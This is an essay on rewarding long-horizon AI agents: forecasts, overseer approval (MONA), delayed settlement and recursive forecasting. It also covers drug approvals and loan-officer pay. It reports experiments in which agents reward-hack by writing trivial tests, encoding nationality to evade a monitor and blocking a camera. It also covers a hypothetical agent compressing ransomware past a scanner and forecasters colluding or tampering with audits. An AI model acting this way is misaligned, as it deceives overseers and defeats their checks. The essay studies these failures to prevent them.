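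A two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users then measured actual listening over 60 days. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more listening time when the system used forecasts than when it waited for realized outcomes. Across all shows the gain was over 10%, although slightly fewer recommendations led anyone to try a show. This is the best evidence for rewarding forecasts, because it compares them directly with realized outcomes. It helped that real 60-day results kept arriving and that the recommender could change the forecast only by learning more about a show. The live version also ranked shows by expected value and did not deliberately try uncertain ones, so the test is better evidence for the forecast than for the full bandit method.

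*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar check on language-model agents in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires over hundreds of turns. The game's running score is an imperfect early signal. In 26% of the pairs of positions compared under the default rules, the position with the higher current score led to the worse final score. On such pairs, off-the-shelf language models picked the better position only 26% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

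Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small model as a judge on 10,800 pairs of positions with known final scores. They got many of these scores by loading a saved game and having the game's built-in players finish it several times. The judge picked the better position in 77.5% of the misleading pairs. Training on real outcomes made the forecast useful. In a separate comparison, a judge trained on replayed outcomes got 61.0% right, while an otherwise identical one trained on a leading language model's judgments got 39.1%.

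To turn the judge into a reward, the researchers had it compare each position s with a few positions whose final scores they knew, which gives a forecasted final score V(s). If R is the real final score and T is the last step, the credit for a move at step t is

Σ 0.9^(k−t) · [V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)] + 0.9^(T−t) · [R − V(s_T)],

where the sum runs from k = t to T − 1. A move earns credit when the forecast rises soon after it, and the last term corrects the forecast once the game is over. For a move 20 steps before the end, that correction has a weight of only 0.12, so most of the reward early in a game comes from the forecast.

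The forecast helped most in the middle of the game. When training games began with 80 turns left, agents rewarded on the forecast improved by 8.94 points, while agents rewarded only on the final score improved by 5.04. With 40 turns left, the forecast group improved by 3.61 points and the final-score group by 7.11. The judge's forecasts in the opening turns had almost no relation to final scores, so for full games the researchers used another reward early on and switched to the judge around turn 35. This produced the largest gains in the last phase of training, but the best of the finished agents averaged 23.4 points, close to the 23.2 averaged by agents trained only on final scores. All these figures are based on actual final scores, so the comparison is fair, and rewarding the forecast worked about as well as waiting for the result. The forecast would presumably have a larger advantage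 where waiting for the outcome takes more time or money than finishing a game.

For coding agents, the late outcome is whether the finished program passes its tests. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, stopped each training attempt after 40 steps and rewarded it on a prediction of the result. They first had a strong language model compare earlier successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task and write a weighted checklist of what the successful ones did. A judge then scored each new attempt against the checklist. Agents trained this way solved 51.6% of the held-out tasks, against 49.7% for agents trained on complete attempts and real test results. Their training also used 52.7% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

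The lead of 1.9 points is small, and the reported error margins leave out variation between training runs. The token count also excludes the tokens used to prepare the checklists. Still, rewarding the forecast worked at least as well as rewarding the real outcome in final tests that ran the code. This is surprising because the forecasts were poor. When two attempts during training had different test results, the judge ranked the successful one higher only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

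Yao and colleagues attribute this to how often each reward was informative. In 34.3% of the groups of attempts, every attempt got the same test result, so those groups were of no use for training on the tests. The judge found too little difference to score in only 9.9% of groups. The checklists may also have helped by passing on advice from a much stronger model. They required real test results for each training task, so the method avoids repeated waiting but still requires waiting for those results once.

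Research ideas are a harder case because citations take years to accumulate. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) extracted the goal and main idea from about 100,000 computer science papers and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year. They used half the papers to train a model that predicts the class from the goal and idea. A second model then proposed four ideas at a time for a given goal, and training favoured those with higher predicted citations. The four ideas share a goal, whereas an earlier 2026 system by Tong and colleagues compared papers with unrelated goals. Kale and colleagues criticise that approach because it can reward a fashionable topic instead of a good idea.

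In a test against real citations, the model put 48.0% of unseen papers in the right citation class and 90.6% within one class of it, while GPT-5 without special training got 27.7% exactly right. But the unseen papers came from the same years as the training papers, so the test doesn't show whether the model can identify ideas that people will cite in the future.

Nobody checked the generated ideas against any real outcome. Three language models judged whether each idea was impactful compared with the published idea for the same goal, and the share approved by a majority rose from 30.7% to 51.7% after training. One of the three approved only 19.9% of the trained model's ideas, while another approved 81.8%. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements only approximate scientific usefulness.

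Their own example gives a reason for doubt. The trained model's proposal for a system to detect fake faces includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody has built the system. Highly cited papers often report such results, and the researchers had tried to keep them out of the training data. The model may have learned to imitate the way successful papers are written, much as the careless coach learned to book interviews.

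## The case for rewarding a trusted overseer's judgement

An experienced job adviser who read the careless coach's messages would soon notice that it was booking interviews for jobs its clients couldn't get. The surrogate index can't detect this because it counts the interviews but includes nothing about how the coach arranged them. Some AI safety researchers would therefore have a person, or an AI system that people trust, judge each action when the agent takes it, and would reward the agent on that judgement alone, even where developers could get real outcomes.

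### Approval in place of results

*MONA* builds on the idea of approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. An agent whose goal was to get clients into work would instead take whatever action it expected to place the most clients, even if the overseer had never thought of it and would reject it. An overseer who rates actions carelessly will probably get a careless agent, whereas a developer who specifies a goal slightly wrongly may get an agent that pursues the wrong goal competently and has a reason to hide it.

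This demands a lot of the overseer. When the coach writes to an employer, a developer who rewards realized outcomes can wait for the reply, but the overseer has to judge the letter the day it is sent. Defenders answer that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, since nobody can wait two years to give feedback on a single action. The agent could make the prediction itself, but then the developer has to trust its idea of a good result. A statistical model could also make it, but only from past records, whereas an overseer can at least recognise a pointless interview.

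Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* extends the argument to long-range forecasting, policy and research, where outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect. Ought, a research organisation that builds an AI research assistant, observes that people often trust work because they understand how someone did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and parts, and they didn't need to see similar telescopes succeed first. Ought would divide long tasks into short ones that a person can check separately. It also describes a compromise for an AI business adviser that might suit the employment office. The adviser imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and uses a forecast of long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good.

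But the telescope is a favourable example, because its engineers could rely on well-tested physics. An adviser's theory of what gets people into work has been tested far less. A sensible overseer might well have approved the therapy at Rikers Island. Ought also concedes that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained on final results have beaten more structured ones.

### How MONA works

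MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a method for training agents using an overseer's approval. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines two or more steps to get a high reward in an unwanted way. They assumed that overseers will miss some bad behaviour. They therefore designed MONA to stop agents from learning strategies that an overseer can't follow, whereas other remedies are meant to make overseers better at recognising bad behaviour.

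At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a_i that maximizes

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j)],

where s_i is the current situation (the state), r is the reward, and the sum runs from j = i + 1 to the last step, T. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because of the sum, training can reinforce an action that earns little now but makes a large reward possible later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's judgement and maximizes

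r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. The agent can still learn a plan that takes months, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

The overseer may base approval on almost anything except the action's actual consequences. The overseer can ask the agent for its reasons, commission research or open a prediction market, where people bet on the result. The risk with a market is that traders may foresee that a trick will earn a high reward and bet accordingly, without the overseer learning that it is a trick. The rule against using consequences excludes the surrogate index, because the interviews a client has attended by week 6 are consequences of the coach's earlier actions. The office's overseer would rate the advice instead.

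*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* treats MONA as a newer name for process-based supervision, the approach that Ought recommends. But some researchers use "process supervision" for a weaker arrangement, in which a judge scores every step but the algorithm still adds up the scores over the whole episode. The agent can then learn to take early steps that make it easier for later ones to score well. The main experiments in *MONA* compare this arrangement with MONA.

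### What each agent has an incentive to control

*MONA* states the difference as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In the diagram, s_i is the state that action a_i directly affects. An ordinary agent choosing a_i has an incentive to control every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T. A MONA agent has an incentive to control s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but no later state or reward.

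The proof is short. For an ordinary agent, a path a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j leads to every later reward r_j, and all of those rewards count towards a_i. Under MONA, these paths still exist, but the later rewards don't count towards a_i, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that matters for that choice.

Suppose the coach could persuade clients in week 2 to ignore the office's surveys, so nobody would contradict its glowing report in week 6. Ordinary training on a week-6 reward could reinforce that request. MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer thought in week 2 that ignoring the surveys was good for the clients. The coach would still have an incentive to make its week-2 advice sound better than it was, because under the theorem a MONA agent can still have reason to control the overseer's approval.

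The theorem assumes that approval doesn't depend on later events, and hacking returned in an experiment where approval depended on simulated outcomes. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. A model might pursue a long-term goal that it picked up in some other way, and *MONA* accepts that its method wouldn't prevent this.

There is a mathematical reason not to expect too much from short-sighted training alone. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and let s′ be the state that follows. An ordinary agent with the reward

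R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, has the same best behaviour as a MONA agent rewarded with M. To earn approval that reflects a client's prospects in two years, an agent may have to think two years ahead, just as an ordinary agent would. So if both signals were perfect, MONA would gain nothing.

The advantage of rewarding an overseer's judgement has to come from how mistakes spread. A reward that is wrongly high in one later state attracts an ordinary agent from many steps away, while an overseer's mistake about one action reinforces only that action. This advantage shrinks if the overseer overestimates a later state. For example, if she wrongly believes that a training course leads to jobs, she will approve each step towards it.

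How well a MONA agent can perform depends on the approval it receives. *MONA* proves that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible continuation, the agent learns the best policy. If the approval equals the expected future reward when a particular expert takes over after the current step, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better, because at every step it can choose the expert's action or a better one. But both proofs assume that someone can work out these expected rewards correctly, which was the office's original difficulty.

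### Experiments with tests, loans and a camera

In the test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received programming problems in plain English. It wrote ten tests and then a program for each problem. A second, fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the ten covered the problem well. The reward for the program was mainly the share of those ten tests it passed. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

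One of the problems is to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. An agent can cheat by testing only ten isosceles triangles. Every test is correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them all.

The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get full marks, worth 0.1, and the agent's program passes all of the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Leaving out small penalties, the agent earns a total of 1.1 with easy tests and 0.8 with thorough ones, so ordinary training favours easy tests. Under MONA, the reward at the first step is 0.1 for either kind of test, so training favours neither.

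The researchers trained ten agents with each method and checked their programs against separate, high-quality tests. The ordinary agents learned to write easy tests, so they earned high rewards for programs that did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both groups received the same feedback and tried writing easy tests during training. They differed only in whether the algorithm counted the program's reward as a reward for writing the tests.

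This is good evidence that the way training assigns credit matters. But MONA gave the agent no incentive to write thorough tests either. The tests presumably stayed useful because the model already tended to write reasonable ones, and a model that tended to write worse tests might have kept doing so.

The second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent summarized each application, then decided from its summary alone, and a monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. Ordinary agents learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, so they scored higher than cash flow alone would allow, and the monitor almost never penalized them. One agent described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant.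 The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect their decisions.

The loan result matters to the case for realized outcomes because the ordinary agents did make more decisions that matched the outcome. Checking the outcome more carefully would therefore not have exposed the problem. An employment office could likewise have perfect records of who is in work and still object to how its coach achieved the figures.

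The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, tests longer plans in a 4-by-4 grid. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for twice the reward.

The researchers imitated a good overseer by working out the best policy under a corrected reward that penalizes pushing in a second box, and used that policy's expected future reward as the approval. They then varied how many steps' rewards counted towards each action. The agent pushed in one box as intended when only the current step counted, as in MONA, but it learned to block the camera when many later steps counted too.

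When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent failed the task more often. Counting a few more steps restored good performance without hacking, even when the errors were large, but counting too many brought the hacking back. The researchers could safely count more steps when blocking the camera took more boxes. However, a developer usually won't know how complicated the undiscovered tricks are.

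Very poor approval can also be worse than none. When the approval had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost the value of a box, MONA prevented hacking less well than it did with no approval. Random errors are still a mild test, because they don't consistently favour any one strategy. A real overseer might always overrate clients who look busy, and training would then teach the agent to keep them busy.

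A further test used neural networks, which are closer to the systems that companies train. In two of three ordinary runs, the agent learned to block the camera, while training with MONA produced the intended behaviour. MONA also retrained an agent that always blocked the camera at first, in about as many training steps as teaching the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA can both prevent a hack and remove one the agent already knows.

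### Replacing the perfect overseer

The overseer in Camera Dropbox knew the answer from the start, but an employment office would have to rely on a few busy advisers. If the coach sends 300 messages to each of 1,000 clients and an adviser spends one minute judging each message, one round of training takes 5,000 hours of the advisers' time, so the office would probably train a second model to predict their judgements.

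*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes a first step towards testing this. Heath, an independent researcher, began with the data the original team had released. In those data, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent hacked the reward 0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it doesn't replicate the neural-network training. One of the three original ordinary runs never learned to hack, so the 91.5% presumably describes a run that did.

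Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

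That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect a lack of skill. Longer training could have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacks, and an approver built this way loses some of that advantage.

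### What approval costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximize the total. This can be an improvement if the measure is flawed, as in the test-writing experiment, but it is a loss if the measure is sound. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low rating, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it.

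In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a move that helps win is good even if it looks strange. A coach that advises a client to turn down a job offer may have found a clever strategy or may be making a terrible mistake, and an overseer who can't tell which will reject the advice either way. The value of this caution depends on how much people trust the outcome measure. It is fairly easy to check whether someone has a job at month 24, so the office loses more by ignoring that outcome than a laboratory would by ignoring a dubious score for research quality.

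MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could write a program that listed the test inputs with their expected answers, and MONA did not discourage this. Flattery is another example, since one pleasing reply can win undeserved approval. Letting the agent explain its reasons helps the overseer judge unfamiliar advice, but also gives the agent more opportunities to mislead her. *MONA* argues that single-step hacks are usually easier to catch and advises developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

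That advice is hard to follow when results are far away. If the coach raises a client's chance of work by 0.15 over 300 messages, the average message adds 0.0005, which is too small for any adviser to perceive. An adviser could judge a month's plan more sensibly, but a plan that long gives the agent much more room for a hack within a single step.

In 2025, the researchers preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of the time. They expected the case for MONA to strengthen as agents became more capable, partly because training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. In their example, an agent whose job is to make money discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then use the scanner's warnings in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing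 the code doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

The employment office would also have to accept that it can't use results to correct the agent's rewards. If an adviser consistently overrates retraining, the office will eventually see this in the month-24 records, but using them to revise the agent's rewards would bring back the outcome-based incentives that MONA removes. The adviser could still learn from the records of clients who had human coaches, though not about advice that only the AI agent gives.

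## The case for rewarding the forecast now and settling later

The employment office could reward the coach on a forecast in week 6, then use its month-24 records to correct the reward. This correction is called the settlement. Supporters hope this approach will combine the speed of a forecast with the reliability of a real outcome.

### How the payments add up

Suppose the office pays the firm one unit for each client in work at month 24, so the final amount is Y. In week 6 the forecast for a client is p1, and the office pays p1 straight away. At month 12 it makes a new forecast, p2, and pays the difference. At month 24 it pays whatever is still missing. The total is

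p1 + (p2 − p1) + (Y − p2) = Y,

because each forecast appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If p1 is 0.55 and p2 is 0.70, the firm gets 0.55, then 0.15, and then 0.30 if the client is in work. If she isn't, the firm owes 0.70 back and ends up with nothing. The office could add a new forecast every month and the total would still be Y.

When the forecasts are honest, each later payment averages zero, because a forecaster that expected to raise its estimate next month would raise it now. The firm therefore receives about the right amount in week 6, averaged over many clients. The firm also has a reason to keep coaching well, because help that works better than the forecaster expected will raise p2.

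The firm would still prefer to have money early. Let d1 and d2 be what one unit paid at month 12 and at month 24 is worth to it in week 6. Then the whole arrangement is worth

p1 + d1(p2 − p1) + d2(Y − p2) = (1 − d1)p1 + (d1 − d2)p2 + d2·Y.

At 5% interest a year, d1 is about 0.96 and d2 about 0.91, so the weights on p1, p2 and Y are roughly 0.04, 0.05 and 0.91. Inflating the first forecast by 0.20 gains the firm less than 0.01, the interest on money it will have to return, while getting one more client into work gains it 0.91. On these numbers, the forecasts hardly affect the firm's incentives, and the office can tolerate quite bad ones.

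### When the settlement never reaches the agent

If the firm expects to close in month 3, later payments are worth nothing to it, so d1 and d2 are both 0 and the formula reduces to p1. The firm's incentive then depends only on the week-6 forecast, not on whether the client ever finds work. The same is partly true if the firm stays open but has spent the money, because it collects the 0.30 when a client succeeds but can't return the 0.70 when she fails. The office could hold some of each payment in a separate account until month 24, but the firm wanted early payment because it has wages to pay now.

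A model in training is usually more like the firm that is about to close. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights is the reward multiplied by g, the direction that makes the actions in the attempt more likely. A developer who stored the attempt could apply p1·g at week 6, (p2 − p1)·g at month 12 and (Y − p2)·g at month 24. If g stayed the same, the three changes would add up to Y·g, just as the payments add up to Y. But g depends on the current weights, and with one training round a week, the weights will have changed 98 times between week 6 and month 24. For the first 46 of those rounds, the model learns from week-6 forecasts alone. If the firm replaces the model after a year with one it has trained separately, the month-24 correction will not affect the model in use.

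Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, has nevertheless suggested that companies will train models in roughly this way. In her description, a model works in short episodes, perhaps an hour long. The company immediately gives each episode its best-guess reward, so training doesn't slow down, and revises the reward as more information comes in. She predicted that companies would do this by default because the revised rewards should make a model better at long-range planning and more likely to pass behavioural safety tests.

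Another participant in that discussion worried that such training might make a model care about outcomes months in the future, which seemed close to what would make it a major danger. MONA deliberately removes this incentive. Anyone who wants settlement to shape the model has to accept the incentive, because a model indifferent to later events won't respond to a later correction. Editing rewards is therefore more effective, but also riskier, for an agent that already plans far ahead than for one that doesn't.

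Settlement can be useful even if the coach never receives it. At month 24 the office learns which forecasts were wrong and can retrain the forecaster before rewarding the next coach.

### Recursive forecasting

The forecaster also has to wait for its reward, and Arun describes what may go wrong if it doesn't. In his story, set in 2032, an AI model called Requiem makes excellent forecasts one or two weeks ahead. Its forecast of a presidential election three months away is more polished than its short-range work but much less accurate. During training, the developers rewarded Requiem soon after every answer. For questions that resolved within about a month, they could base the reward on what actually happened. For longer ones, they used another model's immediate impression of the answer, so Requiem learned to make long-range forecasts look impressive, though it was largely capable of better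 ones.

Recursive forecasting, which Redwood Research published in April 2026, replaces the three-month question with a chain:

1. On August 7, the developers ask the model what it will predict on September 7 about its own October 7 forecast.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7. They reward the August answer according to how close it came to this one.
3. On October 7, they ask who will win and use the answer to reward the September prediction.
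4. On November 7, they reward the October forecast according to the result.

Suppose the August, September and October answers give a candidate a 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 chance of winning, and she wins. Each answer is scored against the next one, and the October answer against the result, so the squared-error penalties are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.10² = 0.01 and 0.30² = 0.09. Each reward arrives within a month of the answer.

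Each month's forecast is scored against the next month's, and October's is scored against the election result. In October, then, the model does best by giving its honest estimate. In September, the best prediction of an honest October forecast is an honest September forecast, and the same reasoning applies in August. Without the real result at the end, the model could answer 0.90 every month and get the maximum score.

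The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. A program keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from each situation s. When it reaches the next situation, s′, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is any reward received on the way, γ is the discount on later rewards and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election there is no reward from the truth before November and no discount, so r is 0 and γ is 1. The bracket becomes V(s′) − V(s), the September forecast minus the August one. With α at 0.1, the August estimate moves from 0.55 to 0.555. The bracket is also the same quantity as the settlement payment p2 − p1. Under settlement the agent receives that difference, while in temporal difference learning the difference corrects the forecaster.

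Arun assumes that the model can already forecast well and needs a reason to try, whereas the usual aim is to make a program better at predicting. His scheme might therefore help even before any training. But the model has to believe that the developers will carry out the later steps. If it suspects a test, it may go back to writing answers that look good. Arun thinks this could be a big problem for developers who haven't built a record of keeping such commitments.

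Small biases can also build up along the chain. If optimism adds 0.02 to each of 22 monthly forecasts, and each forecast also includes the bias expected in the next, the first will be 0.44 too high under a squared-error penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the bias compounds exponentially instead of adding up in equal steps. Training should reduce the problem, because the bias makes each month's answer lower than the model predicted the month before, and the model loses reward for that error.

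An employment office could use the same check. Across many clients, honest forecasts should not rise or fall on average from one month to the next. If they keep falling, the office knows early that the first forecasts are too high. An error that stays the same throughout, such as a mistaken belief that a certain training course leads to jobs, won't show up until month 24.

Arun warns against training another system to push the forecasts up, which is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to use them to reward an agent. He calls the method "pretty fragile to optimization pressure". In his example, the forecasts are about whether some AI will appear misaligned in a later audit, and the system in training could learn to tamper with that audit. He also says the forecaster might collude with its later copies to make rewards easier to get, though he is unsure how serious this is.

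More accurate forecasting would not solve the tampering problem. If the coach finds a way to get false employment letters into the month-24 records, an honest forecaster who understands the trick should predict that the records will show a job. The coach is then rewarded twice, first when the forecast goes up and again when the records match it at settlement. Arun would also limit the method to questions whose outcomes the forecast doesn't much affect, and a forecast used as a reward may not meet that condition.

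### Buying only some of the outcomes

Sometimes the true outcome is available but takes a lot of work to obtain. The office may have enough staff to trace only a few hundred former clients after two years. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) proposes a method for such cases, the Audited Surrogate Bandit. In each round, the program observes the situation, acts, and automatically receives an early signal. It then chooses whether to obtain the true outcome, which it can do up to B times in T rounds.

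The program compares several candidate rules for choosing actions and sets the chance of buying each client's outcome in two steps. Before it sees the signal, it sets the chance higher where the promising rules would give the client different advice, because her outcome can't help choose between rules that agree. After it sees the signal, it raises the chance if the outcome is still very uncertain and lowers it if the signal nearly determines the outcome.

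The program then has to learn from a mix of forecasts and real outcomes without bad forecasts biasing what it learns. Let h be the forecast from the early signal, Y the real outcome, and ρ the chance that the program buys the outcome. The program learns from h if it doesn't buy the outcome and from h + (Y − h)/ρ if it does. Dividing the forecast error, Y − h, by ρ gives it enough weight to also account for similar outcomes that the program didn't buy.

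The careless coach's clients have had three interviews, so the forecast is 0.6, but their real chance of work is 0.3. Suppose the program checks the outcomes of a random quarter of clients and records 0.6 for the rest. A checked success counts as 0.6 + 0.4/0.25 = 2.2 and a checked failure as 0.6 − 0.6/0.25 = −1.8, which average −0.6 when 30% succeed. The overall average is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0.3, which matches the clients' real chance of work. So the office could settle accounts for only a random quarter of clients and still pay the firm the right amount on average, although individual payments would vary widely.

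Lee and Kosorok prove an upper bound on the program's regret, the total outcome it loses compared with using the best of the candidate rules from the start. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is the usual one for a learner that sees every outcome, multiplied by 1 + √(T/B), where T is the number of rounds and B is the number of purchases. It holds even if the forecasts from the signal are wrong. With 10,000 rounds, the factor is 11 for 100 purchases, 3 for 2,500 and 2 for all 10,000, so most of the reduction comes from the first few thousand purchases. No method can avoid the √(T/B) dependence in the worst case, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

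A program can lose much less if it sees the signal before deciding whether to buy an outcome. Lee and Kosorok construct a problem in which the signal reveals which outcomes are informative but never which action is better. A program that waits for the signal loses at most half a unit over all the rounds, where one unit is the largest possible outcome. Any program that has to decide beforehand can lose T/(8B) units, where T is the number of rounds and B is the number of purchases. With 10,000 rounds and 100 purchases, that is 12.5 units.

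Another test of the method used records of people watching short videos. The free signal was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the share of the video they watched. The method had its largest advantage over a version that ignored the signal when choosing what to buy when it could buy between 4% and 8% of the outcomes. With a smaller budget, the method used most of its purchases getting started. With a much larger one, both versions had enough outcomes to do well.

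This method assumes that the true outcome is costly to obtain but available immediately. The program learns Y in the same round that it pays for it, but the office can't pay to find out in week 6 who will be in work at month 24. The method is a good guide to which clients to trace after two years, but the office still has to wait that long.

### Loan officers paid three months late

Experience with people gives some idea of how much a late payment influences behavior. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) had experienced loan officers from Indian banks assess real applications for small business loans. The bank already knew which borrowers had repaid, so the researchers could pay the officers for realized outcomes without waiting.

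They randomly assigned the officers to different pay schemes. The ordinary scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 for declining an application and nothing for a default. A stronger scheme rewarded good loans and penalized defaults, while a volume bonus rewarded every approval. In some sessions, the officers received their performance pay immediately, and in others 90 days later. In the sessions used to study this delay, officers had to pay 3 rupees to see each extra section of an applicant's file, so the number of sections they bought showed how much effort they thought a careful decision was worth.

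With immediate pay, officers under the stronger scheme bought 1.225 more information, on the study's measure, than under the ordinary scheme. When the stronger scheme paid 90 days later, they bought 0.454 less than under the ordinary immediate scheme, though that difference could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison that accounts for differences between officers and between loans, the figures are 0.794 and 0.034. In both comparisons, the delay eliminated the effect of the stronger incentive. Profits per loan moved in the same direction, but varied too much to rule out chance.

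Interest can't explain this, because even at 20% a year, a 90-day wait reduces a payment's value by less than 5%. Cole and colleagues point out that people who are short of credit, or worried about leaving their employer, may discount later pay heavily without being impatient. In the settlement formula, d1 and d2 may therefore be much smaller for real people than the interest rate alone would make them, which leaves more of the incentive on the first forecast.

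The delay also seems to have weakened a harmful incentive. Officers with an immediate volume bonus approved loans that each earned the bank about $166 less than loans under the ordinary scheme. When the bonus was deferred, the shortfall was about $55, although the evidence that the two shortfalls differ is weak. People seem to care less about whatever their pay rewards, good or bad, when the pay is deferred.

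In another test, closer to making a firm return its money, some officers on the stronger scheme received 200 rupees at the start, which they would lose if they approved bad loans. They bought more information than others on the same scheme (1.900 against 1.225), but this difference could also be due to chance, and profits hardly changed. None of the schemes paid on a forecast first and corrected the payment later, and the sums were small, about an hour and a half's wages per session. The experiment supports paying something early more strongly than it supports relying on a distant correction.

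### Drugs approved on early evidence

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs provisionally and settled the decision later. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early signal, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or better. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw approval if it fails. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals up to June 2025.

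For cancer, BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) counts 124 conversions and 31 withdrawals, so a fifth of the settled cases ended in withdrawal. That isn't a bad record in itself, because a forecaster who says 80% should be wrong a fifth of the time.

Early approval has also given patients time they would have lost by waiting. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 178,708 older Americans who received cancer drugs under 90 accelerated approvals before the outcome was known. They estimate that early access added 76,164 years of life. But three approvals produced 68.4% of the gain, and only 45.3% of the patients took a drug for a use that had a survival benefit. Medicare, the public insurer, spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

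The lung cancer drug Zepzelca is the most recent failure. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. Half a year later, a combination of Zepzelca and another drug failed a large trial, according to Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer*. The confirmatory trial took until 2026, and median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, against 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy, according to Attobrah (2026), *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects (35% of patients against 64.4%). The FDA withdrew this approval on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it, but kept the drug's approval for a different use.

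Withdrawal stops future sales for the failed use, but it doesn't make the company return what patients and insurers have already paid. This is like keeping p1 in the job coach formula after Y turns out to be 0. The company also keeps selling until the trial produces a result, so it can profit from a slow trial.

Many trials run late. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano) found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, one of them by 59 months. Other studies that the FDA orders after approval have similar trouble. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a safety study of Tavneos, a drug the FDA approved in 2021 for rare autoimmune diseases. By the autumn of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile,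 the FDA has identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

Good outcomes also tend to be confirmed sooner. Ariadna Tibau Martorell and her colleagues found that cancer drugs with a survival benefit received full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Anyone who judged the early signals by the first cases to settle would therefore overrate those signals.

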